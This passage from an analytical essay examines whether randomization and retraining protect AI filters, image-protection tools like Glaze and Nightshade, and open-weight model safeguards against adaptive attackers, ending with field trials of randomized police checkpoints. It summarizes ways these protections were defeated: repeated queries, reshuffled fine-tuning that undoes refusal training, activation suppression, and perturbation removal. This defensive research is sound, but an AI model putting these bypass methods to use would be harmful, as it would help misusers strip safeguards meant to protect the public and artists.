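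In the two-channel game, both sides know that checking A stops an attack on A but not one on B. With classifiers, the defender has to discover which attacks beat which members of a mixture, and a weak test makes the members look more different than they are. Mixtures may still be useful if developers train them better. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) derives conditions under which mixtures help and reports that a new training method based on them defends effectively against strong attacks.

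### Why a misuse filter may not need a coin

Misuse filters have only two labels, allowed and blocked. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack.

Suppose a company has two filters, and each misses a different rewording of the same harmful request. If the company picks which filter to run by coin flip, each rewording gets through half the time. If it runs both and blocks whatever either one flags, neither rewording gets through. This rule also blocks more harmless requests, and if it blocks too many, the company can instead block only what both filters flag. The coin flip's overall error rate is the average of these two rules' error rates, so at least one of the rules is at least as accurate as the coin flip.

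The tram company couldn't do this with one inspector, but an AI company can run both filters on every request if it pays for the computing. Randomizing between filters therefore makes most sense when running all of them is too expensive, and Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it one of the main attractions of random mixtures that they need little computing. The proof also assumes that the adversary can change an input only by a limited amount, which is easier to define for pictures than for requests in ordinary language.

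The result doesn't extend to three or more labels, where the best classifier is sometimes a random one. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) note that much of the earlier theory covered only two labels, and conclude that randomization can play a "crucial role" when there are more. This matters more for a system that sorts photographs into ten categories than for one that decides whether to answer a question.

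### Random changes to the input

A defender can also keep a single classifier and randomly alter each picture before classifying it, for example by rotating it or adding noise. Researchers had generally assumed that an adversary would need to average the gradient over many random draws before each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on five random defenses using only one draw per step, and adjusted the size and number of steps. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Taking many small steps already averages out most of the randomness. For a defense that randomly rescales pictures, the earlier attack had used 30,000 gradient calculations, and the simpler one used 200.

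Stronger randomness makes attacks harder but also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Developers usually compensate by training the classifier on randomly altered pictures. Gao and colleagues show that as the classifier learns to ignore the random changes, the protection disappears.

They illustrate this with a simple model in which each input is a number. One class is scattered around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses only the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input before classification. If that number has a standard deviation of 1 and the adversary can shift inputs by 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

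| Defense | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random number added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random number added, classifier adjusted for it | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The randomized defense reduces the number of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, because it causes so many errors even without an attack. Gao and colleagues and many others measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, and by that measure the defense seems to help. The majority vote restores ordinary accuracy by canceling the randomness, which leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable as it was with no defense.

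Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs. They tested a defense that applies up to six random transformations in a row. Training the classifier to cope with these transformations raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. When the defense used random noise instead, training weakened the protection considerably but did not eliminate it.

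### Submitting the same picture again

An adversary can beat a randomized classifier by trying repeatedly, just as they can beat the mixture in the two-channel game. If the classifier labels an altered picture correctly 95% of the time, an adversary who submits that picture 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

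If the defender instead chooses the random numbers once and reuses them, the same picture always gets the same label. The adversary's first try is as likely to succeed as before, on average, but resubmitting the picture doesn't improve the odds. Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with randomized smoothing, a defense that labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Against an adversary who kept resubmitting pictures, the random version did worse than the fixed one at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defense's developers had used.

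In the two-channel game, keeping the same draw between tries didn't help, because an adversary who failed at A could switch to B. Fixed noise has a similar limitation. It stops an adversary who resubmits the same picture, but not one who changes the picture after each failure, looking for one the defense misses.

Lucas and colleagues therefore also ran attacks with full access to the classifier, to see whether fixing the noise made it easier to fool. For randomized smoothing, the fixed-noise and random-noise versions were about equally robust once each vote included five or more copies. A second defense, which adds noise and then uses a model to clean up the picture, performed almost identically with fixed and random noise.

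The results are less clear for a third defense, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. The original version, which uses random noise, labeled 88% of pictures correctly under attack. This fell to 67% with the same noise every time and to 83% with two alternating noise patterns. Three patterns matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step. But a defender who fixes the noise completely still loses 21 percentage points, which is a lot. Changing the noise may also have just made this particular attack less effective, so a better attack might close the gap.

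*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning classifiers that add random noise into deterministic ones while keeping their performance. Deterministic defenses are easier to evaluate because a tester who runs the same attack twice gets the same result.

The experiments show that the conditions of the theorem about mixed strategies often fail in practice. The adversary can usually try again, and the options the defender randomizes over often share the same weaknesses.

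### Learning a hidden filter from its answers

Random transformations offer more protection when the adversary doesn't know what they are. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a defense makes attacks harder for someone who knows little about it and can send only a few queries. With more queries, the adversary may be able to infer the transformations, simulate them on their own computer and average over them. Gao and colleagues note that this stops working if the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

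*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates a defender who gives partly random answers so that adversaries can't map the classifier accurately. The randomness misled an adversary who trusted every answer. Another adversary sent each query several times and discarded the queries that got inconsistent answers, which raised the evasion rate by 16.7%.

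Repeating a query works because random errors cancel out. Suppose a filter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time to confuse adversaries who are testing it. If an adversary sends each query five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only about 6% of the time. With eleven repetitions, it is wrong about 1% of the time. The defender still has to give honest users wrong answers 20% of the time. Random answers therefore slow the adversary's learning, as in Muthukumar and Sahai's model of an adversary who sees only a few draws, but they don't prevent it. MELON's secrecy didn't prevent it either.

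Forcing an adversary to make more queries matters if the defender monitors them. A defender who reviews an account's sequence of queries may notice the same request sent eleven times, or dozens of slightly different versions of a blocked one, and can then close the account or stop giving useful answers. Failed attempts would then have consequences for the adversary, which most of the laboratory attacks assume they do not. Pinot and colleagues' proof also relies on a penalty for the adversary, which they say can represent a limited number of queries or a wish to avoid detection.

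The threshold is hard to set because honest users also rephrase blocked requests. A low limit on near-duplicates would catch people like the nurse whose question about a drug was blocked. Adversaries can also spread a search over many accounts. Lucas and colleagues allow for a group of attackers, and 20 people who each submit the same picture once together have the same 64% chance as one person who submits it 20 times. The defender would have to compare queries across accounts to detect them.

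### Retraining on a single example

Of the three remedies, retraining has the strongest laboratory results. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always work at first, and measure how well a company can block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one or a few examples of it.

Their benchmark covers six types of attack, including conversations that escalate gradually and requests written in cipher. For each type, they built one set of attacks for the defender to learn from and two for testing. One test set uses the same technique to ask for other harmful things, and the other uses a variant that the defender hasn't seen, such as a different cipher. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with a separate classifier that screened requests.

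A classifier retrained on a single example would normally learn little more than to recognize that example. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each type of attack, each using the same technique for a different harmful purpose. They compared five ways of using the imitations, such as writing text-matching rules or adding a reminder to the user's request. The best method retrained the classifier on the imitations and an equal number of ordinary requests.

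After one example of each type, this method reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the techniques in those examples and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over the three systems. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar techniques but much worse on variants. The imitations accounted for a large part of the improvement. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained with the full number of imitations. Using the strongest language model instead of the weakest to write the imitations reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, although the trend across models was uneven.

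All five methods made the system refuse more ordinary requests, which Peng and colleagues measured on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase, because they adjusted its blocking threshold after training to keep the refusal rate about the same on the training data. However, they also took the ordinary requests for training from this collection. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned what the collection looks like, so refusals could rise more among other users.

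The simple cycle of breaks and repairs described earlier assumes that each repair forces the adversary to start over. The results on unseen variants support this assumption for small changes to a known technique. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, without looking at the retrained classifier, so the variants are static attacks by Nasr and colleagues' standard. Peng and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows how the imitations are made might find techniques that exploit the process, and they leave this question to later research.

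The benchmark also leaves out the time it takes to notice a jailbreak. It assumes that the company can recognize harmful answers after sending them, though not while the model is writing them. If that takes a month, even instant retraining leaves the system vulnerable for that month. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response inadequate on its own when a single answer could do great harm.

### Retraining over months

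Later studies cover longer periods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labeled data and tracked it for the next nine. The detector's performance gradually declined as jailbreaks changed. Regular retraining kept it up to date, even though it labeled the new data itself. Self-labeling could have reinforced the detector's errors by training it to treat the jailbreaks it missed as harmless, but jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognize most new ones. Retraining might work less well against an adversary who made larger changes between updates.

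Frequent retraining can also make a filter forget what it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) repeatedly updated a filter on jailbreaks it hadn't seen before. For jailbreaks based on fixed templates, the filter reached its best performance after two updates, while a larger filter trained the same way needed four to six. After the last update, the smaller filter still had an F1 score of 85% on older kinds of requests. F1 falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

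Several systems from 2026 automate the process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers every week or month and adds what it finds to its records. This should help against adversaries who copy published techniques, but the search won't find jailbreaks that are kept private. The filter also learns from its own use, which might reveal them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a filter in commercial use through six rounds of updates, each in response to a confirmed problem. Its tests use six threats that appeared during that period, because most standard test sets are fixed and don't include new ones.

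*DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter continuously on new jailbreaks from an automated adversary, rather than waiting for real attacks. The resulting filter caught 95.0% of harmful material on average across nine safety benchmarks, more than any of the filters it was compared with. This is a good result on known material, but it doesn't measure how long a new adversary would need to get past the finished filter.

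*NetGuise* (2026), a study of internet censorship, let the adversary respond after each update. A censor retrains a classifier on examples of disguised traffic, and the people evading it then retrain their own system against the new classifier. After the first update, the success rate of one older evasion method fell from 18.4% to 8.2%, but the retrained system found new gaps. Internet traffic is very different from requests to a chatbot, so the figures may not carry over. Still, a filter will look better just after its own update than after the adversary has had time to respond, and most tests of misuse filters are run only before the adversary responds.

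## Protections that cannot be changed after release: altered images and published model weights

Retraining helps only a defender who still controls the safeguard. Once a photograph has been copied or a model downloaded, its owner or publisher can no longer change the protection on that copy, so an adversary can take years to find a way around it.

### Altered photographs and facial recognition

Tools such as Fawkes can look effective in what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a static game. The owner of a set of pictures alters them, a company trains a facial recognition system on them, and the system is then tested on unaltered pictures. The owner wins if the alterations are nearly invisible and the system misidentifies the person in the test pictures.

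In their dynamic game, the owner posts new pictures in every round, the company keeps all the old ones, and both sides can change their methods as they go. Suppose that in round 5 the company finds a training method that resists every alteration the owner used up to round 3. The company can then train on the pictures from those three rounds and ignore the rest. Even if the owner switched to a much better tool in round 4, that tool protects only the later pictures, which the company doesn't need. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues don't expect an arms race in which owners keep countering better recognition systems with better alterations.

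Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the owner. The tool altered about 70% of that person's pictures, which represented the ones posted online. The researchers kept the other 30% unaltered for the test. They repeated each experiment with 20 different owners and averaged the results.

The alterations worked against WebFace, a recognition model whose developers hadn't prepared for them. It misidentified people protected by the alterations 55% to 77% of the time, and unprotected people 8% of the time. But a company can prepare, because anyone can use the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on pictures of up to half the celebrities and retrained WebFace on both the altered and unaltered versions. The retrained model recognized other protected people as reliably as everyone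 else. This is easier than making a classifier robust in general, because the alteration in a posted picture can't be updated to fool the new model.

They also trained a detector that picked out altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use it to discard altered pictures of anyone who has also posted unaltered ones, and the police could use it to find people who had tried to hide.

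The retraining worked because each tool alters everyone's pictures in similar ways, so a company can use one person's altered pictures to train a model to recognize other people in theirs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might prevent this by using secret randomness for each user. No existing tool did so, and they leave how to design one as an open problem. The secret would resemble Kerckhoffs's key, except that the user could never replace it in pictures already copied. The company could also keep trying new training methods on those pictures indefinitely.

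### The adversary who waits

Secret randomness would not protect users from a company that knows nothing about the tools and adopts better recognition models as they appear. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, still worked against MagFace but mostly failed against a system the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month as LowKey. This system misidentified LowKey's users 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for unprotected people.

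These dates are weaker evidence for waiting than they seem. The original Fawkes reliably fooled only WebFace, the model its developers had designed it against, and failed against models published years earlier. Its developers released a stronger version in April 2021, a month after MagFace, and that version failed against MagFace too. So a company could often switch to another existing model instead of waiting for a new one.

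A separate experiment with ordinary photographs better tests whether alterations keep working as newer models appear. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four image classifiers that were current in 2015. Those four never included the right label in their top five guesses for the altered pictures. A model from December 2015 included it 36% of the time, and one from October 2020 did so 86% of the time, close to its 97% on unaltered pictures. Progress was uneven, as a 2018 model reached 79% but a 2019 model reached only 61%. The experiment altered the pictures that models had to label, whereas Fawkes alters the pictures they learn from, but in both cases the alteration has to work on models that don't exist yet.

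Updating Fawkes did little to protect people who had already altered their pictures with the old version. The April 2021 version caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted when a person used it on all their pictures, but the error rate was 6% when half the pictures had the old alteration and half had the new one. About 500,000 people had downloaded the original version by the time of the update.

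The company could also resist the tools without losing accuracy, by running its most accurate model first and using a more resistant one only when the first was unsure of a match. This combination was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as MagFace alone.

The experiments simplify the real task in some ways that help the company, such as using curated celebrity pictures and protecting only one person at a time. They also help the owner, because every posted picture was altered, and a single unaltered one greatly weakens the protection. Even a perfect tool released today would come too late for most people, because they had pictures online before any of these tools existed and a company could train on those alone.

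### Glaze, Nightshade and artists' styles

Artists with a recognizable style face a similar problem, because someone can train an image-generating model further on a few of their works and produce new pictures in that style. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artwork so that a model trained on it learns a different style. For example, a model trained on altered charcoal portraits in a realistic style might learn a style closer to abstract painting.

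Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 works by each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected images, either unaltered or after weakening the protection with one of four methods, most of which needed only ordinary image-processing tools. People hired online compared each resulting imitation with one made from the artist's unprotected work. Participants would prefer the imitation of protected work about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

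Glaze performed worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to defeat it. Its original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%, but Hönig and colleagues got 30% just by training the model with a different standard script. The most effective of the four methods had a median rate above 40% against all three tools. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and on contemporary ones with little work in the model's original training data (43.5%).

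A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. Hönig and colleagues found that people then preferred the imitations of protected work to those of unprotected work, but this comparison favors the forger, because the protected work was imitated four times and the unprotected work only once. The single-method results suggest that some protection remained. The amount varied widely between artists, and the tools give artists no way to check how well their own work is protected.

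Hönig and colleagues used techniques that already existed when the tools came out, so forgers wouldn't have had to wait to use them. Version 2.0 of Glaze came out after the study and also failed. The developers then released version 2.1 specifically to resist the methods in the study. That update can help protect new work, but a forger may still have copies of images protected with earlier versions.

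The Glaze team confirmed some of these results in its own tests but disputed the conclusion. Removing the protection often removes details of the artwork too, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast work. Art with smooth, flat colors is more vulnerable. The team also rejects the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none. It argues that antivirus programs and spam filters are useful without being permanent, and that artists are willing to update their tools and protect their pictures again.

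The comparison with antivirus programs is imperfect because an update protects the same computer as before, but protecting an artwork again does nothing to the copy on a forger's disk. The team's argument about cost is stronger. A tool that makes forgery slower or worse for two years may save an artist some commissions in those years, even if it fails in the third. Whether the tool is worthwhile depends on what the artist would do without it. For an artist who has to post work to find clients, the main drawback is a slight loss of picture quality. Hönig and colleagues warn that an artist who would otherwise have kept the work offline may be worse off.

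Glaze's developers also keep its code closed, explaining on the project's website that they do so "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Hönig and colleagues still found these weaknesses without the code, by testing the public application. Hiding the application as well would keep it from the artists who need it.

Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to deter companies from using artists' work without permission. A model trained on enough pictures altered with Nightshade learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that companies can ignore requests not to use a picture, and presents the tool as a reason to respect those requests. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers said they aimed to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" and not to break models. They also expected companies to find ways around the tool eventually.

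This plan can succeed even if the company detects every altered picture, because the artist gets what they wanted if the company's best response is to discard them. In that case moving first does the artist no harm, much as a visible commitment to thorough reviews helps the company in the app-review game.

The plan fails if the company can cheaply clean the pictures and use them anyway. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It runs the public tools to produce altered examples, learns what the alterations look like, and removes them from other pictures. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any unaltered ones, and it also worked on Glaze. People had downloaded the two tools a combined 8.8 million times by the time LightShed was released, according to the project's website. Nightshade can still add to a company's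 costs, since the company has to run such a system over millions or billions of pictures, but the added cost may be too small to deter anyone.

### General-purpose removal and watermarks

Both LightShed and the methods Hönig and colleagues used took some expertise to develop. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attacked protected images with ordinary image-editing models and a short written instruction, without any knowledge of the protection. They ran eight case studies covering six kinds of protection, including tools against deepfakes and style imitation. The approach weakened all of them and outperformed existing specialized attacks in the four cases that had them.

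More advanced models were better at removing the alterations. People develop and buy such models mostly to edit pictures, so the adversary gets a better removal tool without anyone having to build one for that purpose. Pleimling and colleagues also designed alterations for two protections with this attack in mind, but the same models still removed them.

Three of the case studies involved watermarks, hidden patterns that let a detector trace a picture to its source, such as a particular AI model. The detector can improve after the picture is published, but it can't find a mark that someone has removed. Pleimling and colleagues see some promise in VINE, a method that puts the mark in a picture's broad, gradual variations, which editing models are less likely to change. However, cropping less than 1% of the picture destroyed VINE's mark.

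### Tamper resistance in published weights

Publishing a model's weights gives adversaries private copies to experiment on, and the only safeguards on those copies are the ones trained into the model. The publisher can release a safer version later, but adversaries can keep using the old one.

The simplest way to remove refusal training is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on examples of harmful answers. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of this training a safeguard survives, and ordinary refusal training survives only a few. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that even apparently harmless training data can undo safeguards, so honest users can remove them by accident.

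Researchers have tried several ways to make a published model's safeguards last longer. RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model so that its internal response to harmful material resembles random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. A later method, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary abilities so that training the model to be harmful makes it worse at both.

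The early results looked strong. The RepNoise paper reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper tested 28 variations of attack and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then repeated some of these tests. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. At two of the training speeds, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the original model. Reshuffling the examples was also enough to defeat TAR.

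*Representation Noising* had already acknowledged this sensitivity. RepNoise survived three passes through the harmful data with one random starting point, but failed after one pass with another at the same training speed. The paper also reported that faster training could defeat it.

Averages are misleading here because the adversary can keep trying until one run succeeds, as with a randomized classifier. The operator of a hosted service might notice the failed attempts and close the account, but nobody else sees them on a private computer. The adversary can also publish the altered copy so that others don't have to repeat the work.

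Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify which attacks it resists and for how long. The rating would help a publisher judge how much harder a safeguard makes an attack, though it couldn't cover techniques nobody has invented yet.

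### Attacks that need no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM are all designed to resist fine-tuning, but an adversary with the weights can attack the model in other ways. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two simple, already well-known attacks that involve no further training. One suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse, and the other interferes with how the model begins its answer.

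The attack on internal activity was much more effective. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 13% to 85%. With SEAM, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. TAR did considerably better, with a rise from 5% to 26%. A request counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, which is reasonable when an adversary can retry privately and for free. But just ten versions, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

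Kuo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards had taught the models to refuse without removing what they knew. They also trained the models to resist this attack, which lowered its success rates by 10% to 20%. That may help against the attacks they tested, but the publisher still has to guess which technique will come next. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

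### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Suppressing a model's refusals won't reveal knowledge the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing certain biology texts from the training data before training several models from scratch. A search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

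The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material and about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this resistance was more than ten times better than that of the post-training safeguards they compared with filtering.

This is the strongest result for a safeguard that nobody can update, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model. An adversary with more suitable text and more computing power might still succeed. The models were small (6.9 billion parameters), and the questions measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack.

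An adversary can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if someone connected the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But none of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the information in the prompt.

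Filtering training data requires the publisher to anticipate the danger before training begins. If a new threat emerges a year later, the publisher has to train another model, and the old one remains in circulation. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialized virology research and still have a useful model, but good programmers need much of the same knowledge that hackers do.

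An adversary with a downloaded model may gain less by waiting than a company with an old photograph. The photograph stays useful as long as the face is recognizable, while a better model may soon replace the downloaded one. But the tools for altering models and supplying them with information also improve. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if the adversary has another AI model that can do the engineering, the value of tamper resistance depends mostly on how much it raises the cost of tampering.

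### Filters around a published model

Many people use published models through a website or app that someone else runs. The operator can add filters and change them later, even though the publisher can't. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested such a defense in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. It marks the user's message as untrusted, reminds the model of its safety rules, and then has the same model review its answer in a separate context before the user receives it.

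They compared this layered defense with the reminder alone and with Spotlighting, the marking technique that Nasr and colleagues also attacked. The static test used one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could read the replies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
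|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

An operator who looked only at the static results for Llama might choose Spotlighting over the reminder, although the adaptive attack beat Spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the reminder. The layered defense did best on both models, but it depends on the model recognizing its own harmful answers, which may explain why it worked so much better on Llama. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test designed to provoke these refusals, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

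Hiding the replies from the attacking model made little difference. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the attack beat the layered defense 48 times when it could read the replies and 41 times when it learned only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the attacker's advantage came from being able to retry, so limiting retries may help an operator more than making refusals less informative.

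None of this constrains someone who downloads the weights, because the defense is separate from the model and they can run the model without it.

### What can still help

A defender who cannot change a protection after release can withhold what the adversary wants. The publisher of a model can filter its training data, or go further by keeping the weights private and offering the model as a service it can still update. Someone worried about facial recognition can keep a picture offline or replace the face in it before posting. These choices have obvious drawbacks, but no future technique can recover a face that the published picture never contained.

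Legislators can change laws after a defense has been released, and the new laws can apply to pictures that a company copied years ago. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore consider legislation the only real hope against facial recognition trained on people's online pictures. The Glaze team hopes its tool will protect artists while slower legal efforts take effect. Existing law may help artists less, since copyright covers particular works and not a style. Laws also work better against an established company than against an anonymous forger.

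The party that moves second can also choose to cooperate. After ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in March 2025, OpenAI announced limits on requests to imitate living artists, according to the LightShed project's website. Those limits protect artists who never altered their pictures, but they don't bind someone who trains a downloaded image model at home. OpenAI can strengthen or withdraw them at any time.

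## Field trials and deployments of unpredictable patrols and inspections

Police and inspectors have dealt with adversaries who adapt for much longer than AI companies have. In India and Chile, researchers randomly assigned them predictable or unpredictable schedules and recorded how drivers and fish sellers responded.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a crackdown on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. The trial covered 223 police stations, 76 of which carried on as usual. Police chiefs first picked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers in their area. The researchers then told 75 stations to hold all their checkpoints on the best road and 72 to rotate among the three roads on random days. Both groups were supposed to hold one to three checkpoints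 a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for one to three months.

Drivers had almost no experience of drunk-driving checkpoints. In the areas without a crackdown, surveyors saw a police checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they visited. A driver caught drunk usually paid a fine of about $50 and temporarily lost the vehicle, sometimes for just a day.

Where the checkpoints rotated, night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36% over the crackdown and the 90 days after it. A typical station recorded about one night accident a month, so this meant roughly one fewer accident every three months. Where the checkpoints stayed on one road, accidents fell by about 8% and deaths by about 22%, and either change could be due to chance. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The paper's abstract attributes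 reductions of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but the main text gives these figures for all checkpoints combined.

The number of drunk drivers caught suggests that people learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The police caught an average of about 1.3 drunk car drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint. This number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the crackdown at fixed checkpoints, but barely changed at rotating ones. Police stations that checked the same road more often also caught fewer drunk drivers each time, and rotation eliminated this effect.

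It is less clear where those drivers went. If they had moved to the second-best road, the police should have found them there. In the week after the crackdown, Banerjee and colleagues asked every station to hold one last checkpoint on that road, and 109 did. Stations that hadn't taken part in the crackdown caught 1.95 drunk drivers on average. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer than that, and stations that had never checked the second-best road caught 32% fewer, although the 32% difference isn't statistically significant.

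Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of how drivers learn, fitted to the results. In the model, a driver who meets a checkpoint on the first road suspects that police are also checking the second, and avoids both. The driver expects much less checking on the third road and soon returns to it. This would explain why fixed checkpoints did so little to reduce accidents, but the paper reports no counts from the third road at those stations, so the drivers' return to it is an inference.

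The trial has other weaknesses. Police held only 63% of the scheduled checkpoints, although the share was similar for fixed and rotating ones. Accident records didn't show whether anyone had been drinking. The researchers registered the trial almost six years after the fieldwork (Banerjee, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2017), so the registry entry can't show which comparisons they had planned in advance.

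In the model, whether rotating checkpoints is the best policy depends on what drivers already know. If the police can hold 20 checkpoints in 120 days and drivers start with the beliefs they had in 2011, the best plan spreads the checkpoints over 100 days, with 8 on the main road and 12 on the other two, and reduces drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the crackdown, but not the locations, raises this to 72%. If drivers already know from experience how the police operate, a 20-day crackdown with 90% of checkpoints on the main road works better, because it quickly shows the most drivers that a crackdown has begun. The police still need the other 10%, since drivers who knew that the other roads were never checked would immediately switch to them.

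### Illegal fish in Chile

Drivers in Rajasthan could only avoid checkpoints, but fish sellers in Chile also found ways to pass inspections. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and endangered fish, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a trial with the country's fisheries agency, Sernapesca, during the 2015 ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets. The vendors travel in groups, and each group sets up in different neighborhoods on different days of the week. The trial covered 106 groups, and inspectors visited 83 of them. They visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and 44 on days that the researchers varied from week to week. The researchers also varied whether a group got one visit a week or two. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two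 weeks' earnings. The inspectors didn't know they were part of a study.

To measure sales that vendors had reason to hide, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak trained 29 people to pose as shoppers, who visited stalls about 900 times and asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. The table shows how inspections changed the share of stalls selling hake, compared with groups that received no inspections. The first two rows cover inspections on their own. The others also include groups in areas where the agency ran an information campaign for consumers.

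| Type of inspection | Sales counted | Change, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fresh hake on display | −17.8 | 8.2 |
| All | Hake in any form | −13.0 | 8.9 |
| Predictable days | Hake in any form | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable days | Hake in any form | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Once a week | Hake in any form | −16.2 | 9.0 |
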